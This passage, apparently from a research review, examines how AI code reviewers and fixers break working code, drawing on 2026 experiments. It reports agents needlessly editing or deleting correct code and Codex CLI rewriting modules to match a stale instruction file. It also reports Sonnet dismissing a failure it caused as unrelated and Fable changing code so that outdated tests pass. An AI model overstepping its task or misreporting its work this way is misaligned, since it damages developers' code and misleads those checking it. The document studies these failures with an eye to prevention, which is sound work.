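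One of the corrections is also a problem for the conclusion, because no small edit would have fixed Claude's draft. Claude had wrongly tried to solve the problem by counting the connected parts of a network. GPT-5.5 replaced this with dynamic programming over a tree, which builds the answer for the whole tree from the answers for its branches.

According to the paper's table of cases, GPT-5.5 restored the values in the data structure in its own draft, but the discussion section credits Claude with that repair and presents it as typical of Claude's restraint. Claude's only fix in the table removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading GPT-5.5's answer. The paper doesn't say how many of Claude's other 25 fixes to GPT-5.5's drafts were similar. Every draft that failed only because of formatting makes GPT-5.5's 71.6% score understate its programming ability and makes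 the benefit of review look larger.

The six cases include one rewrite that helped and one that hurt, along with one small edit that helped and two that hurt. They are a small selection from the 80 results that changed across the four pairings. A proper test would compare the size of the change with the outcome for every draft, including working drafts that reviewers changed without breaking. The researchers have released the drafts and final programs needed to do this. The test would still need to account for problem difficulty, because a reviewer has more reason to rewrite a solution to a hard problem and is more likely to get the rewrite wrong.

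### How far the result carries

The reviewer in this experiment also made the fixes, so no author agent could reject its findings. It also had to output a complete program every time. Both conditions probably raised the number of regressions. On a pull request, a reviewer usually comments on particular lines, and a fixer that leaves the rest of the file alone has fewer chances to break it.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a more realistic arrangement on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks. An author agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program, then edited it after reading a review from a separate call to the same model. The pass rate was 77% without review, 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two. Qiu and Gill regard these differences as noise. In a third design, a second agent challenged the review before the author agent edited anything, and the pass rate was 87%.

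We can't tell from their totals how often review broke working code. About 81 programs passed without review and 24 failed. Even if the reviewed programs started from the same drafts, the total could have stayed the same with no fixes and no regressions, or with as many as 24 of each. Reitich applies this reasoning to an older result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

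Reitich also measured how often revision breaks working code. Llama 3.2, a small open model, wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. When the model revised those 357, it broke 28 (7.8%). A second run was identical except that Reitich added material on each task from another small model, Mistral. This time, Llama broke 100 programs (28%). The added material was not a review comment, but the situation was similar because the model was revising a working program alongside another model's text. Larger models would probably break fewer programs, so the increase between the two runs is more informative than either figure alone.

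Xiang and colleagues' problems are also single-file contest puzzles. Each states exactly what the program must do, and no other code depends on the answer. In a repository, a fix can break something in another file, but the existing code and documentation can also keep a reviewer from raising a false alarm. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a milder early result from real repositories. After GPT-5.5 made a guided second pass over 470 tasks, seven that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed. Suzhen Zhong, who studies agentic code review at Queen's University in Canada, told LeadDev that projects' aims, complexity and review culture vary too much for individual benchmarks to reproduce easily.

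The reviewers could not run code either. If they had been able to test their new programs on the examples in the problem statement, they might have caught some of their own mistakes.

### Counting only the bugs that review finds

Many tests of AI reviewers take a set of known bugs and count how many the reviewer finds. This gives some information about f but none about r. Greptile, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, ran such a test on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using pull requests written by each. Each model found more of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own. By that measure, GPT-5.5 is a good choice to review Claude's code. Xiang and colleagues found it to be the most damaging choice of the four, because they also counted the working programs it broke. The two studies used different tasks, so both results could be right.

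A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, raised this objection in April 2026 during a discussion of Sashiko, which Gushchin (2026) had announced two weeks earlier in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch (a proposed change sent by email) on the main Linux kernel mailing list and several others. One user, Paf (2026), defended Sashiko in *False positive identification rate* by citing its validation. Its developers had run it on patches that had passed human review but later needed a fix, and it had caught about half of the bugs.

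In *False positive identification rate*, a reply in the same thread, iabervon (2026) called this "one direction of validation". If the tool catches half of the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, it makes the code worse. iabervon doubted that developers always fix the real bugs and ignore the false alarms, as people usually assume, and was particularly worried about false alarms that are too convincing. The usual assumption sets r to zero in the formula, so false alarms waste time but do no damage.

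If developers fix every bug that Sashiko catches (f = 0.5) and 95% of patches are correct when they arrive, the formula implies that the review does net harm when it breaks more than about one in 38 correct patches. Sashiko's validation used only patches known to contain bugs, so it could not measure that rate.

Paf replied that the point was fair in the abstract but "seems overblown". In Paf's own use, Sashiko's firm bug reports had never been wrong, although its more tentative comments were of lower quality. Another kernel developer, calvinowens (2026), wrote in *Neat* that Sashiko had correctly identified a bug he should have caught, but had also proposed "some confusing solutions which I allowed to confuse me". He had often learned something by working out why a false alarm was wrong, though he understood why someone short of time might not want to.

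## What do agents do when told that correct code is wrong?

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer rewrote the program itself. When a separate fixer handles the comments, r in the earlier formula has three factors:

r = share of correct drafts that get a false alarm × share of those the fixer edits × share of those edits that break the code.

The false-alarm experiments measured the first factor. Several other experiments start with correct code and tell an agent, or hint, that something is wrong with the code. They measure either whether the agent edits the code or whether the edit breaks it, and occasionally both.

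### Needless edits to clean pull requests

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 30 pull requests to open-source projects, five of them clean. The agent had to check each change against the project's conventions, "fix any problems the pull request introduces" and keep its edits minimal. Each of three models worked on each clean pull request five times, for 25 runs per model. Runs that edited only tests or comments counted as leaving the code unchanged.

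| Model | Left the code alone | Edited it needlessly | Deleted the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 (64%) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 21.6 |

Fable, the largest of the three models, edited the most lines and altered every correct change. Its five deletions are themselves regressions because each removed what the pull request had added.

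These agents had been asked to fix any defects they found, but nobody had told them that a defect existed. Wynter also had Copilot review the pull requests and gave its comments to Haiku and Sonnet. Each edited the code of the clean pull requests in 12 of 15 runs. Without the comments, Haiku had edited the code less often and Sonnet more often, so the comments had no consistent effect.

When the agents worked with CodeAssure, a tool that checks code against each project's rules and also warns about deleted files, they changed none of the clean pull requests. But these agents were told to fix the checker's findings, and it reported none, whereas agents working alone were told to review the whole change. Wynter, whose company sells CodeAssure, acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the checker's effect from that of the instructions.

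Apart from the deletions, the study doesn't show how many needless edits broke something. The agents had no build tools, so they couldn't compile the code or run tests, and Wynter later compiled only the successful repairs of planted defects. Of those 851 repairs, 50 did not compile, all in Rust or C++. Needless edits made under the same conditions probably broke some builds too, but the rate may differ because repairing a real defect is a different task.

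The sample is also small, since each model's 25 runs are repeats on the same five pull requests. "Clean" means only that Wynter planted no defect, so some of the edits may have been improvements. But neither the checker nor nine free code-analysis tools found anything wrong with the changed lines.

### Bug reports about bugs that no longer exist

A larger experiment gave agents a specific complaint that was no longer true. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from GitHub projects. Each agent received the original report after the developers' fix had been applied, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents could run the project's tests, and the latest commit was the fix, but the five models still made needless edits in 35–65% of cases.

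Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the prompt for two of the models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

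The last two prompts both include an instruction to check whether the bug exists. Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in roughly 80% of runs under each, but it left the code unchanged more often when the prompt explicitly allowed it to. Apparently, concluding that code is correct is not enough to stop an agent from editing it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes the same behaviour under repeated requests to tidy up code. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it had declared that no change was needed.

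This supports writing "no change needed" into a fixer's prompt as an acceptable answer, but doing so also led both models tested to leave faulty code alone more often. Gloaguen and colleagues tried the prompt on 150 projects where an earlier agent had left an inadequate fix. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3% when the prompt also allowed it to change nothing. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

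When the researchers removed the project history and the ready-made test environment, needless edits became more common. Sonnet left the code unchanged in 50.0% of cases, down from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5%, down from 60.5%. Because the researchers removed both at once, the drop can't be attributed to the missing test environment alone.

Many of the needless edits may have been harmless. Among the runs where Sonnet edited code that was already fixed, 47.1% included an edit with no real effect on behaviour, according to a GPT-5.4 judge. But 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, which is a riskier kind of edit. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the needless edits but did not report how many broke a test.

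### Rejecting correct work at random

Cuadron and Gupta did measure breakage. As an agent worked through a chain of 20 BOBA-Bench requests on one project, they sent it a rejection after every request it failed and, at random, after some it completed correctly. In both cases, the same message said that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification", without naming a defect, then told the agent to fix this and prohibited changes to test files.

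After a rejection, the agent had one round to repair the code. It worked in the same conversation where it wrote the code, and it could run tests. If it broke a correct submission, the chain ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each worked on 100 chains at five false-alarm rates, which ranged from 10% to 50% of correct submissions being rejected.

| Outcome of a needless repair round | GPT-5.6 Sol (2,143 rounds) | GPT-6 Astra (2,295 rounds) |
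|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the same code | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Changed the code, which still passed | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Broke the code | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The agents edited correct code almost every time when told it was wrong. The code still passed the hidden tests after about 98% of the needless rounds, though those tests may have missed some damage.

A mistake in the first run of the experiment hints at why the agents almost never left correct code unchanged after a rejection. The software had left the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agents could open, and GPT-5.6 Sol read at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of chains. It resubmitted its code unchanged in 11.3% of needless rounds, but in only 1.2% when the chains where it had seen the files were excluded. It could leave correct code alone when it had direct evidence that a rejection was false, but it rarely treated its own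 testing as sufficient evidence. Cuadron and Gupta hid the files and repeated the experiment, and the table shows the results of the repeat.

### How a 2% breakage rate adds up

A breakage rate of 2% per needless round sounds small, but an agent may go through many rounds on the same project. If a share p of correct submissions receives a false alarm, and each needless round breaks the code with probability b, then over 20 requests

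chance of at least one break = 1 − (1 − pb)^20.

With b = 2%, the formula gives 3.9% when one in ten correct submissions is rejected and 18.2% when half are. It assumes that all 20 submissions are correct when they arrive and that a break on one request doesn't change the chance of a break on the next. In practice, some projects are probably more fragile than others, so breaks would cluster in those projects and affect fewer chains than the formula predicts.

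In the experiment, false alarms ended 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's chains and 6% of GPT-6 Astra's at the one-in-ten rate. At the one-in-two rate, they ended 10% and 12%. Those two figures are below 18% partly because the measured breakage rate was closer to 1.5%. Real failures had also ended many chains early, so the average chain at the one-in-two rate had seven or eight needless rounds instead of ten.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared how many chains the agents completed with and without false alarms. When only real failures triggered a rejection, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 60 of the 100 chains and GPT-6 Astra completed 64. False alarms can reduce completion only by ending chains that would otherwise have finished, so the predicted losses are 3.9% of Sol's 60 chains and 18.2% of Astra's 64.

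| Correct submissions rejected | Predicted loss | Measured loss, GPT-5.6 Sol | Measured loss, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 2–3 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| One in two | 11–12 points | 13 points | 11 points |

The agreement is close, but the measured losses are uncertain by about eight points in either direction, so a breakage rate of 1% or 3% would also fit them.

Both models completed slightly more chains when every other correct submission was rejected than when there were no rejections at all (47 against 44, and 53 against 49), because rejections of incorrect submissions led them to repair some real failures. However, at that rate of false rejection, the needless rounds used about a third of all model calls.

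### A fixer that did not write the code

In many review pipelines, the fixer doesn't have the conversation in which the author agent wrote the code. In one version of their experiment, Cuadron and Gupta began each repair round in a new conversation. The agent received the request and the same rejection message, and had to work out from the repository what had already been done.

The models broke passing tests more often. At the one-in-two rate, the three models with complete results broke a passing test in 4.0–4.5% of needless rounds. GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.0%, compared with 1.6% when it continued its own conversation. At the one-in-ten rate, five models did so in 3.5% to 11.4% of needless rounds, but these estimates are rough because each model had only 140 to 169 such rounds.

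Claude Opus 5.5 had at least one regression in 28% of its chains when it received rejections only after real failures, and in 44% when it also received false alarms on half of its correct submissions. It completed 67 of 100 chains with the false alarms and 69 with no rejections at all, so the false alarms cancelled out the benefit of the genuine rejections.

In a fresh conversation, the agent has no record of what it tested or why it chose a design. Agents broke correct code more often in fresh conversations, which suggests that having this record helps them keep correct code intact. The rates for fresh conversations are therefore the better guide to review-induced regressions whenever the agent applying the comments is not the one that wrote the code.

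### Rewriting code to match an outdated file

Agents did the most damage to working code in an experiment that had no reviewer. Developers often give coding agents an instruction file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that lists a project's conventions. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which this file contradicted the code. One project's file required `print` for messages, but every existing module used Python's logging system. All the projects' tests passed at the start.

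Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project twice. Both usually followed the file's instructions when writing the new code. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing modules to match, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when Xu and Wu restored and ran them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. It pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, while Codex CLI mentioned it in two.

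Codex CLI could have done the rewrites competently and still produced the 17 failures. In a project called kanbanlite, the code defined its board columns as an enumeration, a fixed set of named values, but the instruction file called for plain text constants. Codex CLI replaced the enumeration, so the original tests could no longer import it. Any agent that fully followed that instruction would have broken those tests.

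Xu and Wu think agents followed the outdated file over the code because they receive the file as an instruction but see the code only as output from a file-reading tool, which they are trained to rank lower. When one sentence was added to the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the agents stopped rewriting the code and the tests passed in every run. If Xu and Wu are right, a pipeline that pastes review comments into the fixer's prompt gives a mistaken comment the same priority as the outdated file. A fixer that fetched the comments with a tool might give them less weight. Xu and Wu did not test review comments, so this is a guess.

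### Why breakage varies more than editing

Needless edits were common in most of these experiments, but breakage ranged from under 2% of needless rounds to 17 of 20 rewrites.

| Experiment | What the agent was told | Could it run tests? | Needless edits | Broken code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynter, agents alone | Fix any problems | No | 64–100% of runs | Five deletions; otherwise not measured |
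| Wynter, with Copilot | Act on these comments | No | 80% of runs | Not measured |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Specific bug report, out of date | Yes | 35–65% of runs | Not reported |
| Cuadron and Gupta, same conversation | Verification failed | Yes | About 99% of rounds | 1.4–1.7% of rounds |
| Cuadron and Gupta, new conversation | Verification failed | Yes | Not reported | 3.5–11.4% of rounds |
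| Xu and Wu, Codex CLI | Follow a convention the code doesn't use | Yes | Large rewrites in 25% of runs | 21% of runs |

Being able to run tests probably accounts for some of the difference. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, look for bugs in C++ contest programs and fix them over repeated rounds, without running anything. In the trials that started from correct programs, a round broke a working program between 1.5% and 42% of the time, depending on the model, how much randomness the researchers allowed, and whether the model edited one block or returned the whole file. The upper end is far above anything in BOBA-Bench. But both models are small and old, so the gap can't all be due to the missing tests.

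Tests didn't protect the projects in Xu and Wu's study, probably because of what the agents were told to do. A bare "verification failed" message lets the agent choose what to edit, so it can add a check or rename something, run the tests and submit code that still works. A message that identifies a particular piece of correct code as the problem, like the invented complaint about ratings equal to the limit, removes that choice. If the agent complies, a good test will fail, and the agent has to decide whether to trust the test or the comment. Cuadron and Gupta's message also prohibited changes to tests, which made it harder to resolve such a conflict in favour of the comment.

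*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In its experiment, models received buggy programs along with a confident human diagnosis that pointed to the wrong place in the code. The open-source models had a lower pass rate with this diagnosis than with none. This shows that specific wrong advice is harmful, but because the programs were already broken, it doesn't show how often such advice breaks working code.

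Outdated tests can also lead an agent to break correct code. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function that formats lists. It ran the project's visible tests and found two failures in a neighbouring function, because an earlier request had deliberately removed a colon from that function's output and the tests still expected it. The agent noted that the failures predated its work and were outside its task, then put the colon back "so all tests pass". That change broke correct behaviour and caused two hidden tests to fail. The other nine models all completed the request on their first attempt, and Fable did so in five of its eight attempts.

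Agents may also be less likely to undo correct work if they record their evidence for it before reading a complaint. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested five Gemini models with mistaken criticism of correct work. In single exchanges about code patches from one benchmark, the criticism caused the agent in 9–28% of cases to abandon a requirement it had already met. Bui then had the agents record their main claims, the checks behind each claim and their confidence before they saw the criticism. If the complaint was vague and the claim it disputed was well supported, the agent was to keep its work and ask which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the agent was to test that case and edit its work only if the test failed. Reversals fell to almost zero for all five models. Writing the same record after reading the complaint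 gave very little of the benefit, which suggests that agents reinterpret their own evidence after being told they are wrong.

Bui also ran the test closest to a real review round. On 110 repository tasks, the agent submitted a finished patch and then received a review complaint about one requirement. Recording claims in advance reduced the damage from invalid complaints for all four of the smaller Gemini models in that test. However, the complaints were part of the benchmark and did not come from a reviewer agent that had misunderstood the patch.

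None of these experiments gives a reviewer agent's own false alarms, with their locations, explanations and proposed edits, to a fixer that can run tests, and then uses hidden tests to count how often the code breaks. The result could change r considerably. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of correct implementations. If these false alarms did only as much harm as a bare rejection in the same conversation, about 1% of correct drafts would break (58.4% × 1.7%). If they did as much harm as the outdated instruction files did with Codex CLI, about 12% would (58.4% × 21%). When three-quarters of drafts are already correct, the review would have to fix 3% of the wrong drafts to break even in the milder case and 37% in the worse one.

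Cuadron and Gupta already have most of what such an experiment needs. In their review experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected about 640 correct implementations, all of which have hidden tests. But the fixers in their repair experiments received only the standard message.

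## Why do fixes go beyond the review comment, and do limits on edits help?

A fixer can also break working code while acting on a correct comment. The best evidence comes from Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), an experiment with a separate author agent, reviewer and fixer. Imbue, a company that builds software for working with coding agents, selected 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects. It ran the author agent on all of them, then chose subsets for the review experiments.

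The author agent and the fixer both ran in Claude Code. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or Vet, an open-source review agent. Each agent worked in a fresh environment without access to the others' conversations. Imbue used hidden tests to score the code before and after the fixer's edits. Because some tests pass only some of the time, Imbue ran the tests four times on each patch and kept the lowest score.

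Review did not change the mean score by a statistically significant amount, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. Imbue doesn't give the size of the average change, so it could be a small gain or a small loss. Some fixes were useful but didn't affect the test results. In one task, for example, the program repeated a setup step on every call because it never recorded that the step was finished, and the fixer added the missing line. In another task, review raised the score of the author agent's draft from 22 of 23 tests to all 23 with every combination of fixer model and comment length that Imbue tried.

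To isolate the damage caused by fixes, Imbue took 15 tasks where the draft already passed every test and had Vet review the drafts. Vet raised findings on eight. Six of these asked for more tests, and the other two reported a logic error or a possible runtime error. After fixers acted on the findings, one of the 15 tasks (7%) had regressed. That rate is about the same as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, but with only 15 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 30%.

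Imbue makes Vet, a reviewer that the post describes only as open source. The post's main conclusion is that reviewers raise legitimate issues and weaker fixers mishandle them. This conclusion favors Imbue, but the two cases the post describes in detail support it.

### Two sound reviews that led to broken code

In the first case, qutebrowser, a web browser, was misreading colours whose hue is written as a percentage. Claude Opus fixed the bug, and all the tests passed. Vet commented that the patch had no regression tests and asked for tests covering percentages and boundary values. The fixer, which ran the weaker Claude Sonnet, wrote them. It also rewrote the rounding in the colour calculation, which nobody had asked for, and an existing test of the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)` began to fail. Sonnet ran the tests, dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes" and finished. The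 same test would have passed if Sonnet had run it before editing anything.

The other case comes from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. Opus had moved Ansible's use of SELinux, a Linux security system, behind a new compatibility layer that ten files relied on. The draft passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review reported a memory leak, a typo and some code that never runs. Imbue gave Sonnet the review in two forms. The full comments ran to over 6,000 characters and included the reviewer's reasoning, while the summaries had fewer than 1,000 characters.

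With the summaries, Sonnet dealt with all three problems by changing four lines of source code, and the score stayed at 16. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files to restructure the SELinux code, and the score fell to 8. All nine fail-to-pass tests, which the draft had passed, now failed. The other eight tests must therefore all have passed, one more than before, so a pipeline that ran only the project's existing tests would have recorded an improvement.

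### Longer comments, larger edits

Imbue counted the lines that fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer and comment | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, full comment | 11 | 58 |
| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet, full comment | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 |

A few very large edits raise Sonnet's averages. If Imbue ran each combination once per task, as the totals suggest, the 343-line edit accounts for almost half of the lines Sonnet changed after reading full comments. Without the largest edit in each row, Sonnet's averages would be about 26 and 10 lines, so the difference between long and short comments doesn't depend on one bad trial. Comment length made little difference for Opus.

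Imbue thinks the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to devise its own approach, which it got wrong. A longer comment may also mention more code, and a fixer might try to change everything mentioned. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the summaries were both shorter and less detailed.

How a pipeline attaches comments to code may also matter. Lamberti (2026), in *Line-Anchored Feedback Cuts Token Costs and Improves Correctness in AI Code Editing*, gave models the same requested changes either in one general prompt or as comments on particular lines. With line comments, Claude Opus generated 22% less text and Claude Sonnet 58% less, and correctness across all seven models rose by two points. As in Imbue's trials, Sonnet was more sensitive than Opus to how the feedback was presented. But the amount of text a model generates only roughly indicates how much code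 it changes.

### Why models change more than they need to

Models also over-edit when there is no review comment at all. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions, planted one or two small bugs in each and asked models to repair them. Because the researchers had made the bugs, they knew the smallest repair, which never touched more than two lines. They measured over-editing as

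excess edit = distance from the buggy code to the model's repair − distance from the buggy code to the smallest repair.

The distance between two versions of a function is the number of tokens (the words and symbols of the code) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The average excess was 0.195, meaning that a typical passing repair changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily. For one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

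The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 530 of the most excessive repairs from five models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again in a different way, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Many repairs did more than one of these. All 530 passed the tests, including those that changed what the function returned.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models behaved as though someone had asked for robust code, when the task was to correct one mistake. Sonnet's rounding rewrite in qutebrowser looks like the same behavior, since it was apparently meant to improve a calculation that already worked. *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* offers another explanation for agents that work in many steps. While searching for a solution, an agent makes speculative or temporary edits, and some stay in the final patch after the agent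 has abandoned the idea behind them.

A fixer may also change more code when another model wrote it. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write the same Rust functions, then apply changes from real pull requests to their own and each other's versions. The four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models generally edited their own code less than other models' code, by up to 14%. This held in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't show this pattern, so the finding may not explain why Sonnet changed so much of Opus's code.

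Excess edits can cause regressions even when a model finds the right bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted up to four bugs in each program and asked models for minimal repairs. In an inspected sample of repairs that contained correct edits but still failed the tests, 39.2% fixed every planted bug and failed only because they introduced new errors.

The same benchmark measures precision, roughly the share of edited lines that a repair needed. On its harder set, which includes code from real repositories, GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84% against 76%) but had lower precision (61% against 78%). In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made excess edits more than four times as large as Opus 4.7's. Both results are consistent with the damage GPT-5.5 did as a reviewer when it rewrote Claude's working drafts.

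### Asking the fixer to do less

Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. Its alternative prompts allowed the fixer to skip some of them. One told it to act only "when you are confident the fix is correct", and another to skip any issue it wasn't confident it could fix without breaking existing behaviour. According to Imbue, the exact wording hardly mattered. Every softer version reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, but barely changed Opus's behaviour.

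The post's text gives no figures for this result, including how many regressions the original prompt caused or how many valid findings the fixers skipped, and it doesn't define "catastrophic". The number of skipped findings matters because Gloaguen and colleagues found that permission to change nothing also made agents leave faulty code alone more often. Imbue recommends that people handle whatever the fixer skips, which works only if the fixer lists those issues and somebody reads the list.

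It is also unclear why permission to skip an issue would have prevented the qutebrowser regression. Adding tests was easy, so Sonnet would probably not have skipped that request, and no comment had asked for the rounding rewrite. The warning about existing behaviour might have helped, but only one of the two softer prompts that Imbue publishes includes it.

Telling a model to preserve existing code addresses the extra edits more directly. When Zhu and colleagues ended their request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. Edits became smaller in all 50 combinations of model and settings. GPT-5.5 at its high setting, one of the heaviest over-editors, nearly halved its excess, while Claude Opus 4.7 had little to reduce. The higher pass rate suggests that some of the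 unnecessary edits had been breaking the repairs, which makes the result encouraging for review pipelines.

In other experiments, such an instruction was not enough on its own. Every model in the main results of *Precise Debugging Benchmark* was instructed to make minimal edits, yet GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 40%. Without the instruction, its precision was below 20%. Claude Code had a precision of only about 50% even when it could see the tests and their results.

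Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B, a small open model, a stricter prompt that listed what to leave alone, including names, control flow and error handling. Its edits became slightly smaller on code from three of the five models and larger on code from the other two. Size alone can't explain the failure, because small models did respond to the instruction from Zhu and colleagues. Task difficulty was probably part of the reason, since Olmo3 7B passed all the tests on fewer than a quarter of the tasks with its ordinary prompt.

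An instruction seems to work better when it resolves a specific conflict. In Xu and Wu's experiment, a sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of Codex CLI's choices that matched the existing code from 0.8% to 88.3%.

### Limits that a pipeline can enforce

A pipeline can also compare the files before and after the fixer's work and reject an edit that breaks a rule. The benchmark for coding agents in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind and fails a run if the agent has changed any file outside an allowed set. Few projects seem to set such limits. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a search of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries.

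Nobody appears to have tested a review loop that caps how many lines or files a fix can change, or that restricts the fix to the commented lines. The table below gives judgements about what would have happened under four possible limits in Imbue's two cases and in the invented online shop example, where the fixer deleted a necessary guard because of a false alarm.

| Limit | Rounding rewrite in qutebrowser | 113-line restructuring in Ansible | Deleted guard in the shop | Necessary fix it could block |
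|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 60 changed lines | probably allowed | blocked | allowed | renaming a widely used function |
| Only the commented lines, plus new tests | blocked | mostly blocked | allowed | correcting the same mistake elsewhere |
| Source files protected when the comment asks only for tests | blocked | allowed | allowed | repairing a bug that a new test exposes |
| "No change" accepted as an answer | probably allowed | possibly avoided | possibly avoided | a difficult but genuine repair |

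The 60-line cap would have allowed every edit Opus made in Imbue's 64 trials, since the longest was 58 lines, but it would have blocked Codex CLI's typical 198-line rewrite in Xu and Wu's experiment. A cap of three changed files would also have blocked the Ansible restructuring. The pipeline would then need a way to handle the rejected edits, because discarding them would also lose any correct fixes they contained. For Ansible, the obvious next step would have been to try again with the summary.

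But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its danger. The shop's guard was only two lines long, and any cap that allowed the fixer to edit at all would let it delete a one-line guard. Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 functions, changing only a single token in half of them, and every function then failed its tests.

Limiting the size of edits can also prevent necessary work. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that fell as its edits grew. Its edits became roughly half as large, and more of them passed the tests on code that other models had written. But the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks, and when asked to rename something, it often failed to change the name throughout the code. Zhu and colleagues used a similar reward on a different small model and got smaller edits without a loss of general coding ability. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026)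 reports that such training improved a combined measure of correctness and extent of repair by up to 31.4%. None of these experiments trained a fixer on review comments.

### Restricting where the fixer can edit

Restricting which files the fixer could edit would have suited the qutebrowser case better than a cap. Vet's comment called for tests, so a rule that let the fixer edit only test files would have stopped the rounding rewrite. A pipeline could have applied that rule to six of the eight findings that Vet raised on working code. If a new test exposed a real bug, the fixer would have to report it and leave the repair to another round or a person.

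Most other comments are about source code, and confining the fixer to the lines they mention can block the right repair. One pull request in Wynter's study added a required parameter to a function but left four existing calls without it. The checker, CodeAssure, reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected only that call, although it repaired the whole defect in all five runs without the checker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the parameter a default value, which made all four calls valid with one edit to the function. Restricting edits to the reported line would have allowed Haiku's incomplete repair and blocked the default-value fix.

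Limiting where the fixer can edit can contain overreach, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken comment about working code, because the fixer will damage the lines the comment refers to. In the shop, the reviewer's comment was attached to the guard, so the limit would still have let the fixer change it.

Protecting whole files is simpler, since a program only has to compare file names and contents. But the fixer must be able to edit the files it is repairing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their instructions, points out that file-level policies can't prevent all unintended edits inside a file the agent may change, such as a new function signature. A policy that allowed Sonnet to edit qutebrowser's colour code for any reason would also have allowed the rounding rewrite.

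How well file limits work also depends on who enforces them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a process in which any change outside the declared files must stop the round, but agents following instructions carry out almost all of the controls. A fixer that has just ignored the scope of a comment may not reliably judge whether it has stayed within the declared files, a problem that an external comparison of the files avoids.

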